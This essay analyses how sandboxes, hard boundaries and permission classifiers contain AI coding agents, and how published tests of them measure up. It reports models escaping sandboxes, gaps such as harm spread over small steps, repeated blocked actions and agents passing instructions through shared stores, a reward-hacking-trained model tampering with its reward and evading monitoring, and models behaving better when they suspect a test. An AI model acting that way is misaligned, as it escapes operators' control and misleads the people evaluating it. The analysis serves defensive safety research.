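Sammler, Garg and colleagues give a formal version of this argument in *The High-Level Benefits of Low-Level Sandboxing*. They show that sandboxing lets programmers reason about "robust safety", which means that trusted code stays safe even alongside arbitrary untrusted code. A proof of robust safety covers every program that could run in the sandbox, including one written by an enemy, so it doesn't rely on a representative test set. The guarantee applies only to the trusted code and the property proved, and it depends on the sandbox matching its mathematical description.

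By the same reasoning, a defender doesn't need to determine why an agent is misbehaving. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends treating an agent as an insider threat, where "insider" refers to the agent's access and abilities rather than its intent. The category includes both a well-meaning agent that bypasses a control to finish its work and an agent that an attacker has taken over. CoSAI attributes most of the incidents it reviews to agents pursuing ordinary tasks, but still concludes that a sandbox must contain a model that tries to escape.

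Willison similarly distrusts lists of supposedly safe commands and prefers to assume that an agent's command could do anything its process has permission to do. This amounts to setting m(a) to 1 for every action the hard boundary allows and asking what damage would still be possible. If that damage is acceptable, the classifier's accuracy matters much less.

A safeguard that stops a determined model will also stop a confused one. We need a separate argument to conclude that a safeguard against accidents will also stop a misaligned model. For a hard boundary, that argument depends on whether engineers have built the boundary correctly, whether it covers the harm in question, and whether it leaves open another way to do the same harm.

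### Building the boundary correctly

A boundary with an undiscovered flaw is a patchy safeguard with very small gaps. If it lets through one dangerous action in a million, a test with a few thousand accidental actions will almost certainly find no failure, and ordinary users may never see one. The flaw's rarity protects less against a model that can search for it.

This has become a practical problem. Schneier (2026) says in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that this "won't work" and quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits. In the test, GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Such a machine has too many features that might have flaws, including ones that seem innocent.

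In May, Anthropic reported that the standard virtual-machine and sandboxing software in its products had been dependable, and that the parts its own engineers had added were the ones that failed. Despite their apparent disagreement, this report and Trail of Bits's can both be right, because Anthropic described how its products had held up in use and against the attacks it knew of, while Trail of Bits gave a capable model the task of escaping. The Trail of Bits test is closer to the case of a misaligned model, at least one with comparable skill and enough time to use it.

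A failed sandbox is also weak evidence that sandboxes cannot work. After one of OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation in July 2026, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, argued that an openly available 2025 model could have done the same with suitable tools. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder than they were. If he is right, better engineering would help a great deal. Even so, the word "sandbox" in a product's description does not justify setting m(a) to zero.

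The boundary also has to exist wherever the code runs. Nesbitt notes that Swift Package Manager sandboxes certain code on a Mac but not on Linux, so a user who learned about the protection on a Mac would not have it there. If the only risk is an accident, the user might never notice the difference, because most code does no harm even when nothing confines it.

### Harms outside the boundary

Even a perfect boundary stops only the actions it covers. The placeholder in Deno's sandbox keeps code from stealing a key, but the code can still use the key through the proxy. If the key permits deleting records at the approved service, an agent can delete them without learning what the key is. Protecting the records would require a key that lacks permission to delete them.

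CoSAI describes a case from August 2026 in which a consumer agent running on Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The gym's booking interface did not check whose reservation a customer was cancelling. The agent had legitimate access to that interface, so no sandbox that let it book a class would have prevented the cancellation. CoSAI calls this a failure of authority rather than containment. Containment determines which systems an agent can reach, and authority determines what it may do there and to whose property.

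Nothing in the case suggests that the agent had a goal of its own. But a misaligned model with the same access could have made the same request, and a tighter sandbox would not have stopped either of them. An interface that let customers cancel only their own bookings would have stopped both. Like a sandbox, that restriction is a hard boundary, but it belongs in the gym's system.

The agent's output is harder to deal with, because an agent that isn't allowed to produce anything is useless. Kelly and Fuh point out that their strictly confined library can still return false answers. They imagine a hijacked compression library that receives the message "attack at dawn" and compresses "surrender now" instead. The library has stayed inside its sandbox and used only its intended output channel. They propose that the receiving program treat everything from the library as untrusted.

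For a coding agent, the corresponding output is code that someone will run later, often with far wider access than the agent had. Nesbitt identifies the same gap in software installation, where a sandbox confines the installer but the installed program then runs with the user's full privileges. What comes out of the sandbox still has to be checked separately. Accidental bugs in an agent's code also require review, but reviewers who expect accidents may look for the kinds of bug that careless programmers leave, and are less likely to look for a flaw that the agent deliberately placed where it would seem reasonable.

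### Permitted routes to the same harm

A boundary may cover one route to a harm while leaving another open. In Cowork, a user's files reached an attacker's account through Anthropic's own approved domain, even though the egress control worked as designed. The control checked the destination, so m(a) was 0 for an upload to an unapproved address and 1 for an upload of the same files through the approved domain.

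Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's domain only if they carry the session's own token. The rule used to allow traffic to any Anthropic account, and now it roughly limits traffic to the user's own account, which is the limit needed to prevent the harm. The original attack came from an outsider, but the new rule would also stop a misaligned model from using that route to send files to someone else's account. A hard boundary built against outside attackers can therefore also protect against a misaligned model, provided that engineers make it restrict the right thing.

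Another problem is that agents in separate sandboxes can sometimes still communicate. In a passage from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that Willison reproduces, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes separately sandboxed agents that found they could leave one another instructions in a shared store of software packages. The instructions changed what the receiving agents did. All of the agents had permission to use the store.

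Green argues that email, Slack and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents. Combined with text that can take over an agent, they would make possible a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Agents did influence one another through the store, but the worm is a forecast, and Green notes that nobody has yet seen a self-replicating prompt injection outside research.

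His example also blurs the division between causes. If a misaligned model writes an instruction in a shared document and a well-behaved agent follows it, that is prompt injection for the agent. A defence against injection might well prevent this, but it would do nothing about the model that wrote the instruction. A company that tests each sandbox with only one agent inside would not find out how the agents behave when they share a permitted channel.

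### Adding safeguards together

Anthropic recommends overlapping safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less if they miss the same things. If two safeguards each missed 17% of dangerous actions and their errors were independent, together they would miss about 3% (0.17 × 0.17 = 0.029).

Two patchy safeguards can do better or worse than an independent pair. If each misses 17 kinds of action and none of these overlap, together they stop everything in the test set. If both miss the same 17 kinds, the second safeguard adds nothing. If both miss three of the same kinds, the combined score is 3%, the same as for the independent pair, but a model whose actions all fall within those three kinds is never stopped.

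Combining safeguards that work in different ways is therefore better than combining two classifiers that look for the same signs. Anthropic concluded that the attack in the phishing exercise could only have been stopped in the environment, by network rules that blocked the outgoing request or file restrictions that kept the credentials out of reach. Either would have covered the gap left by defences that depend on the user's intent. But the upload through Anthropic's own domain got past both the network rule, which allowed that destination, and the model-level defences, which by Anthropic's account had nothing unusual to catch.

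## What tests of the safeguards measure

Published failure rates for auto mode range from 0% to 81%. Anthropic revised the classifier between some of the tests, but much of the difference comes from which dangerous actions the testers used. Readers need to know where those actions came from to judge how well a rate applies to a misaligned model.

### Auto mode's first evaluation

In its March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported results for three sets of actions. Staff ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from employees' Claude Code sessions to find out how often it interrupts harmless work. They tested it on overeager behaviour using 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. They also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outsiders.

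The table separates the results of the classifier's fast first pass from those of the full process, in which a slower pass reviews whatever the first one flagged.

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower pass makes auto mode bearable to use. The fast pass alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, while the two together blocked about 40. But the slower pass also releases some dangerous actions that the fast pass had caught, including about 39 of the 57 missed data thefts and more than half of the missed overeager actions.

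In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat that as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Staff tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A misaligned model could wait for loose wording like this, which helps an overeager agent only by chance.

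The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. Anthropic compared this design with alternatives on its cases of overeager behavior. The classifier did worse when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Hiding the reasoning should help most against a misaligned model, which has the strongest motive to write a false justification, but the comparison used agents that were trying to help.

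The 17% figure is also very uncertain. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

Even that interval depends on treating the 52 cases as a random sample of overeager actions, but they include only actions that someone noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the fast pass and to choose what the classifier sees, so the classifier may do somewhat worse on new cases. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as Qu and colleagues point out, the company tested a single agent on a closed set.

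The 1,000 data thefts give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but that precision applies only to the kinds of theft that Anthropic's staff generated.

### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

OpenAI relied on synthetic cases for its main safety tests of Auto-review because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though they considered most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

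OpenAI's 9.7% comes from synthetic cases and Anthropic's 17% from real ones, and neither company tested its reviewer on the other's set. The two figures therefore don't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode at stopping overeager agents.

OpenAI also reports a 3.9% miss rate on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench. There, Auto-review gets credit for a whole sequence of actions if it would reject any one of them, which is a much easier standard than catching each dangerous action. A reviewer with an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action would get credit for 99.5% of sequences containing three. The standard makes sense if one refusal ends the attempt, but Auto-review normally lets the agent continue after a refusal.

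### The tests behind the new default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, its main evidence was a comparison with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

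The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than a developer who could lose a live database. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, given its size.

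Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that got past auto mode also tended to get past the testers. If these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, they would have reduced its misses from 116 to 110.

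The vendor planted the dangerous commands in this study, and no agent chose them, so they do not represent any particular cause of harm. The study measures how well people and the classifier recognise clearly dangerous commands, which a misaligned model would have reason to avoid using.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has the opposite problem, because the actions came from agents at work but the comparison was not controlled. Staff took sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity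 level staff tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If, hypothetically, the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, a slightly lower rate for manual approval. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

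The grading model did not record why an agent had acted. The count could include overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, recklessness and prompt injection. It could also include a misaligned model's actions, but only if the pipeline had first flagged them, and they would look the same as accidents in the count.

Apollo Research's two-week exercise with synthetic attacks came closer to testing the classifier against an intelligent opponent. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

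The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But these results compare the old and new classifiers on the same attacks, so they do not measure how many new gaps Apollo would have found if it had started again, targeting the revised classifier, as a persistent opponent would.

### Prompt injection scores

For the August announcement, Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded, though OpenAI released a new version of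 Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

This result depends much more on the Claude models than on auto mode. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That left about one attack in a thousand for auto mode to stop, too few to measure how well it does so. The Codex figures are better evidence about a reviewer, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. Auto-review was associated with a fall of about two thirds in that rate.

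The 720 attempts also provide less evidence than 720 independent attempts would, because each of the 72 scenarios was repeated ten times, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at about 0.4%. If each scenario counts only once, the limit is about 4%. The attacks were also developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so no attacker in this test adapted to auto mode or to the models that used it.

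Willison (2026) reported that later in August an outside researcher got a different kind of attack past auto mode in most of a small number of runs. The attack was not a prompt injection in the classic sense.

Other benchmarks give attackers more than one attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that on a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. Opus 5 had a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. In its system card for the newer Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust to date on an external injection benchmark.

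Models have clearly become better at ignoring instructions from strangers, but a misaligned model would need no stranger to persuade it.

### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, found the highest failure rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests that a developer might make. The agent has to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The requests vary in how directly they state the task, how many targets they cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Some name a single job, while others refer to "the stale jobs" across a range of ticket numbers. For every request, a fixed answer key lists what the agent may change.

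Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second Claude model compared each action with the answer key, and a human who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions that went beyond the permitted targets.

Part of the reason is that 51 of these actions were file edits inside the project folder, which never reached the classifier. Such edits made up 36.8% of all the actions. The benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the records instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using a convenient tool, not trying to evade the classifier.

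The test environment probably made this route more common than it is in ordinary software projects, where editing a text file does not usually delete anything elsewhere. But some teams do control live systems through files in a project folder, and the gap affects them.

The classifier also did badly on the actions it saw. It allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted ones (31.9%). Auto mode made little difference to the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, which was 29.7% with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode.

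Ji and colleagues say their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic took its cases from everyday work, while AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Both results can be accurate for the same classifier, because its average result depends on the mix of actions tested.

They also found that the classifier was less likely to catch an unauthorised action when the request named a single target. The overall miss rate was 94.4% for those requests and 77.6% for the broadest ones, although differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. They suspect that the classifier treats large batches as a sign of danger instead of checking whether each target is authorised. If so, a model that made small, precise changes would be caught less often, even if it didn't know why.

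A later study gives a reason not to treat the 81% as a measure of the classifier's judgement. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer allowed 54% of unauthorised actions, Codex's allowed 93% and Qwen Code's allowed 80%. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user had never said whose files to delete. The reviewer had no way to know this rule, though a cautious one might have blocked the deletion anyway.

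Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the products' reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

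The Claude Code figures are based on only 24 unauthorised actions. In three rounds of judging under the original requests, the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its verdict on the same action can change between rounds. An agent that repeats a blocked action may therefore eventually succeed, even if it has learned nothing about the classifier.

When the researchers reran all the tasks with the limits stated, no agent proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Stating the limits helped because the agents followed them and the reviewers could enforce them. A misaligned model would have no reason to follow a limit that stood in its way, so the only protection left would be the reviewers' enforcement. The miss rates of 8% to 26% measure that enforcement, but they come from actions that helpful agents proposed while guessing what the user wanted.

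Codex's remaining errors show one way enforcement can fail. In a second run with the limits stated, its reviewer correctly classified 76 of 84 unauthorised actions as having little support from the user. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A model that could spread harm over many small steps would benefit from this.

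A classifier can also have a low miss rate because it blocks too much. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's reviewing model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. The change made the classifier less usable and no better at telling permitted actions from those it should block.

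A safeguard may allow even a clearly dangerous action if the user appears to have requested it. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege agents' defences leave open, tested auto mode by having the agent propose a series of tool calls. When the instruction for a call was in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every call. This is often right, since users are entitled to make decisions about their own systems.

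### What hard boundaries cost

All of these tests cover safeguards that judge actions. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents inside hard boundaries, but it measured how much useful work the agents lost, not how much harm the boundaries prevented.

The study tested 12 combinations of a model and its agent software on 89 command-line tasks, running each task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent had full administrator rights and an unrestricted network. The middle level removed the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the network to a list of approved domains, made most of the file system read-only and blocked every route back to higher privileges. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they encountered them only as errors.

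Under the strictest level, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest drop, and by 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. But Grok 4.5's costs rose by 167.3%, compared with 21.4% for Sonnet 5. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the restrictions ruled out. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

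The agents rarely gave up when a boundary stopped them. The share of runs that ended unusually early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. About a third of runs at the strictest level hit at least one block, and those that hit the network limit were refused 10.5 times on average. Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of one model on two tasks. They attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not download it.

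These workarounds were legitimate, and the agents had ordinary tasks with no harmful goal. But the workarounds show that capable agents normally keep trying after being blocked.

Before each run, the researchers confirmed that every restriction was active and tried several known ways around it, such as using a different network port. This was a sensible way to check that they had switched the restrictions on correctly, but no capable opponent searched for unknown flaws. The researchers say they did not measure how effective the restrictions were as security.

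### Whether any test included a model with its own goals

None of these tests involved a model pursuing its own goals. The agents behind Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, and those in AmPermBench and its retest, were trying to do what a user had asked. In the data theft tests, in the study with 1,053 people and in Apollo's exercise, the dangerous actions came from testers or from synthetic data. The attacker in the injection tests had a goal, but was an outsider who first had to persuade the model. Anthropic later replayed transcripts of the 2026 break-ins with auto mode's refusals, but it says that even those models were trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given.

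The nearest substitute for a misaligned model is an agent instructed to get harmful actions past a reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a separate line of research that does this. Because the researchers choose the agent's goal, such a test cannot estimate how often a model would turn against its users, but it can measure how often a safeguard fails when a model looks for actions the safeguard will miss.

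## How models behave when a sandbox is weak

A flaw in a sandbox does no harm if the agent doesn't exploit it. In November 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a study of how often its models leave such flaws alone. The researchers gave Claude models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful just outside. Anthropic now runs this evaluation, Siren, on new Claude models before deploying them.

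Capable models can break out of common containers, and *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) concludes that this is a real risk with current frontier models.

### What Siren measures

Siren has 26 weakened sandbox environments, including containers and virtual machines. The agent gets an ordinary job in software development or operations, and something useful for the job, such as a credential, a file or a simulated internet service, lies outside the sandbox. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the agent never receives permission to leave, but the prompt may add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, published by the Chinese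 news site DoNews, that the weak sandboxes sit inside a stronger one to protect real systems.

Suppose an agent has to update a service but lacks the password, which is in a file outside the sandbox. Siren has a separate measure for each step the agent might take:

- The agent reaches outside if it accesses anything beyond the boundary, or tries to.
- It uses outside material if it then works with the password.
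- Anthropic calls this "misaligned use" only if no reasonable reading of the task allowed it. If the prompt had put the agent in charge of the whole machine, using the password might be defensible.

"Misaligned" has a broad meaning here, because the third measure depends on whether the agent had authority, not on its goals. The bait always helps with the assigned task, so an overeager or reckless agent can score badly without a goal of its own.

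Six Claude models took the test without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products. The four newer ones, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models of the 5.5 series, reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Misaligned use occurred in 0.6% to 1.6% of their scenarios, or at most about one in 13 of those in which they reached outside. The older models had much higher rates of misaligned use, at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

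Faisal also reports results from a separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, which recorded how often models used outside material. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 in about 5%, and Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 each in just over 3%.

Reaching outside the sandbox is weak evidence of bad intent, because an agent searching for a missing file may not know where the boundary is and may stop once it finds out. Misaligned use is harder to excuse, and it fell sharply, from 25.8% to below 2%. Anthropic has not fully established why. According to 杨, its researchers think that training on examples and tasks that teach models to respect boundaries may have helped.

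### Rules, a reporting tool and auto mode

The simplest remedy was a short addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The addition specified the type of sandbox and listed six rules. One rule required the agent to stop and say so if the task needed something the agent hadn't been given.

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
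| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Describe the sandbox and state the six rules | Fell by 68% to 96% of the original rate |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | Fell to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

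Pressure to finish had little effect on whether agents reached outside the sandbox, but text they could read as permission had a large effect. This suggests that many of the models that reached outside had misjudged what the user allowed. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that agents given ordinary requests stopped proposing unauthorised actions once the user stated the limits.

The rules worked less well on at least one of the older models. 杨 reports that they brought the newer models' rates down to about 2% or less. Those models started at 21% to 32%, so their rates must have fallen by roughly 90% or more. The smallest reduction, 68%, therefore belongs to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, the two models that misused outside material most often. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that rules work equally well on every model.

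The wording of a rule may matter too. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic advised outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording still applies if someone misconfigures the sandbox. The other wording becomes false, and a model that finds a working connection may then treat the internet it sees as simulated.

The reporting tool gives the agent an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. This probably helps most when an agent is trying to be useful but finds no legitimate way to complete the task.

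Auto mode blocks commands rather than changing what the model chooses to do. In *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, Cross (2026) reports that auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched restricted test material in 96% to 100% of cases of misaligned use. It therefore missed at most 4%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's original test on overeager actions.

Anthropic obtained these figures by replaying recorded commands to the classifier offline. The agent could not respond to a refusal, so the figures do not show what it would have tried next. The models had also chosen those commands to finish a job, when there was no classifier to get past. O'Rahilly and Kaviani used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it, so the classifier might do worse on unfamiliar scenarios.

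If Anthropic ran each scenario once, Mythos 5 produced about 440 cases of misaligned use and each newer model produced about 10 to 27, so a block rate for one of the newer models would depend on very few commands.

With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% (about two scenarios) in Mythos 5. This is a strong result for models like these.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren cannot support that conclusion, because Anthropic deliberately weakened every wall in it. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that the measures are no substitute for configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

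Sealing a sandbox can stop agents from exploiting its loopholes without any change to their instructions or inclinations. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic on training coding agents, describes 60 trials in an environment that its researchers had left open. The agents succeeded in 39 trials (65%), and in 19 of those they used loopholes to get the answer. With the sandbox sealed, no run did so, and the success rate was 50%. A smaller model exploited the loopholes much less often, and the researchers take this as a sign that stronger reasoning helps a model find and use them.

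### Why the rates do not predict ordinary use

Anthropic presents Siren's figures as measures of behaviour under pressure, not as estimates of how often escapes happen. The chance that an agent misuses a weak sandbox in an ordinary session is roughly

s × u

where s is the chance that the session contains a weak sandbox with something useful outside, and u is the chance that the agent misuses it in that situation. Siren estimates u under deliberately tempting conditions, without product safeguards, and does not estimate s. If s were one in 10,000 and u were 1.6%, misuse would occur in one session in 625,000. If s were one in 100, it would occur in one in 6,250.

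Sandboxes are sometimes weak by accident. In August 2026, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had made use of flaws in several misconfigured sandboxes. No case compromised a system outside the sandbox, and where Anthropic had used its own sandbox tooling, it found no model that broke out to reach outside resources. The search covered evaluations of unreleased models, so it can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are on customers' machines.

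Comparisons between models also need some caution. Anthropic's alignment researchers built a different set of tests by searching for scenarios in which models fail, and they warn that such scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were testing at the time. Another model may have a lower failure rate partly because nobody looked for the version of the scenario that would make it fail. Siren makes comparisons fairer in one way, since every model faces the same fixed scenarios, but a scenario may still be more likely to cause failures in some models than in others.

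A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The model may mention this in its answer or written reasoning, or it may show only in the model's internal activity, which researchers examine with interpretability tools. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will get a lower rate in Siren than in the same situation in real use.

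Mythos 5.2 is one of the models for which evaluation awareness matters most. For its system card, the document in which a company describes a model's tests, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity in transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness. In 43% of them, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The main complaint in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

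*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, measured such an effect in a related model. In a baited environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This comparison used a single environment, and the post describes its findings as very tentative. However, Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark, which had exploitable flaws but was not designed as bait. Its good behaviour in obvious traps may therefore not carry over to accidental flaws.

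In another evaluation, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Both explanations could also apply to Siren, and each may be partly right.

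Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem when the concern is a misaligned model. A well-behaved model leaves the bait alone because it has no authority to take it, but a misaligned model that recognised the test would also leave it alone, to avoid discovery. A low score would be expected from either, so it cannot rule out a misaligned model.

### A model trained on flawed tasks

Anthropic ran an experiment in August 2026 that came closer to producing a misaligned model. It concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a task's scoring is flawed, the model may learn to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

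Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments with this kind of flaw. Models had already cheated in some of them during training runs, and reviewers had found that others allowed cheating. Staff then ran a range of evaluations on the model, including simulations based partly on real incidents from that summer. Another language model produced the results of every command, so the agent never touched a real system.

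The model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. It broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outside companies. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, the program that calculates its score, and to give advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

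Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several publicly available Claude models. None misbehaved to the same degree, though some may still have misbehaved, and the released models may have been more likely to recognise the simulations as tests. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the two versions differed only in the additional training. It is good evidence that learning to cheat on tasks can make a model willing to do much worse things.

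The experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, but such tasks also reach ordinary training. In a review that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfigurations, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more severe incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents that did happen. It does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of misalignment.

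### Whether a rule would stop a model with other goals

Much of the reaching outside the sandbox in Siren looks accidental. The newer models did it far less when the prompt did not encourage them to search widely, and they nearly stopped when the prompt stated the limits. Mythos 5's misaligned use of the bait is closer to recklessness. No reasonable reading of the task allowed it, but the bait still helped with the assigned job.

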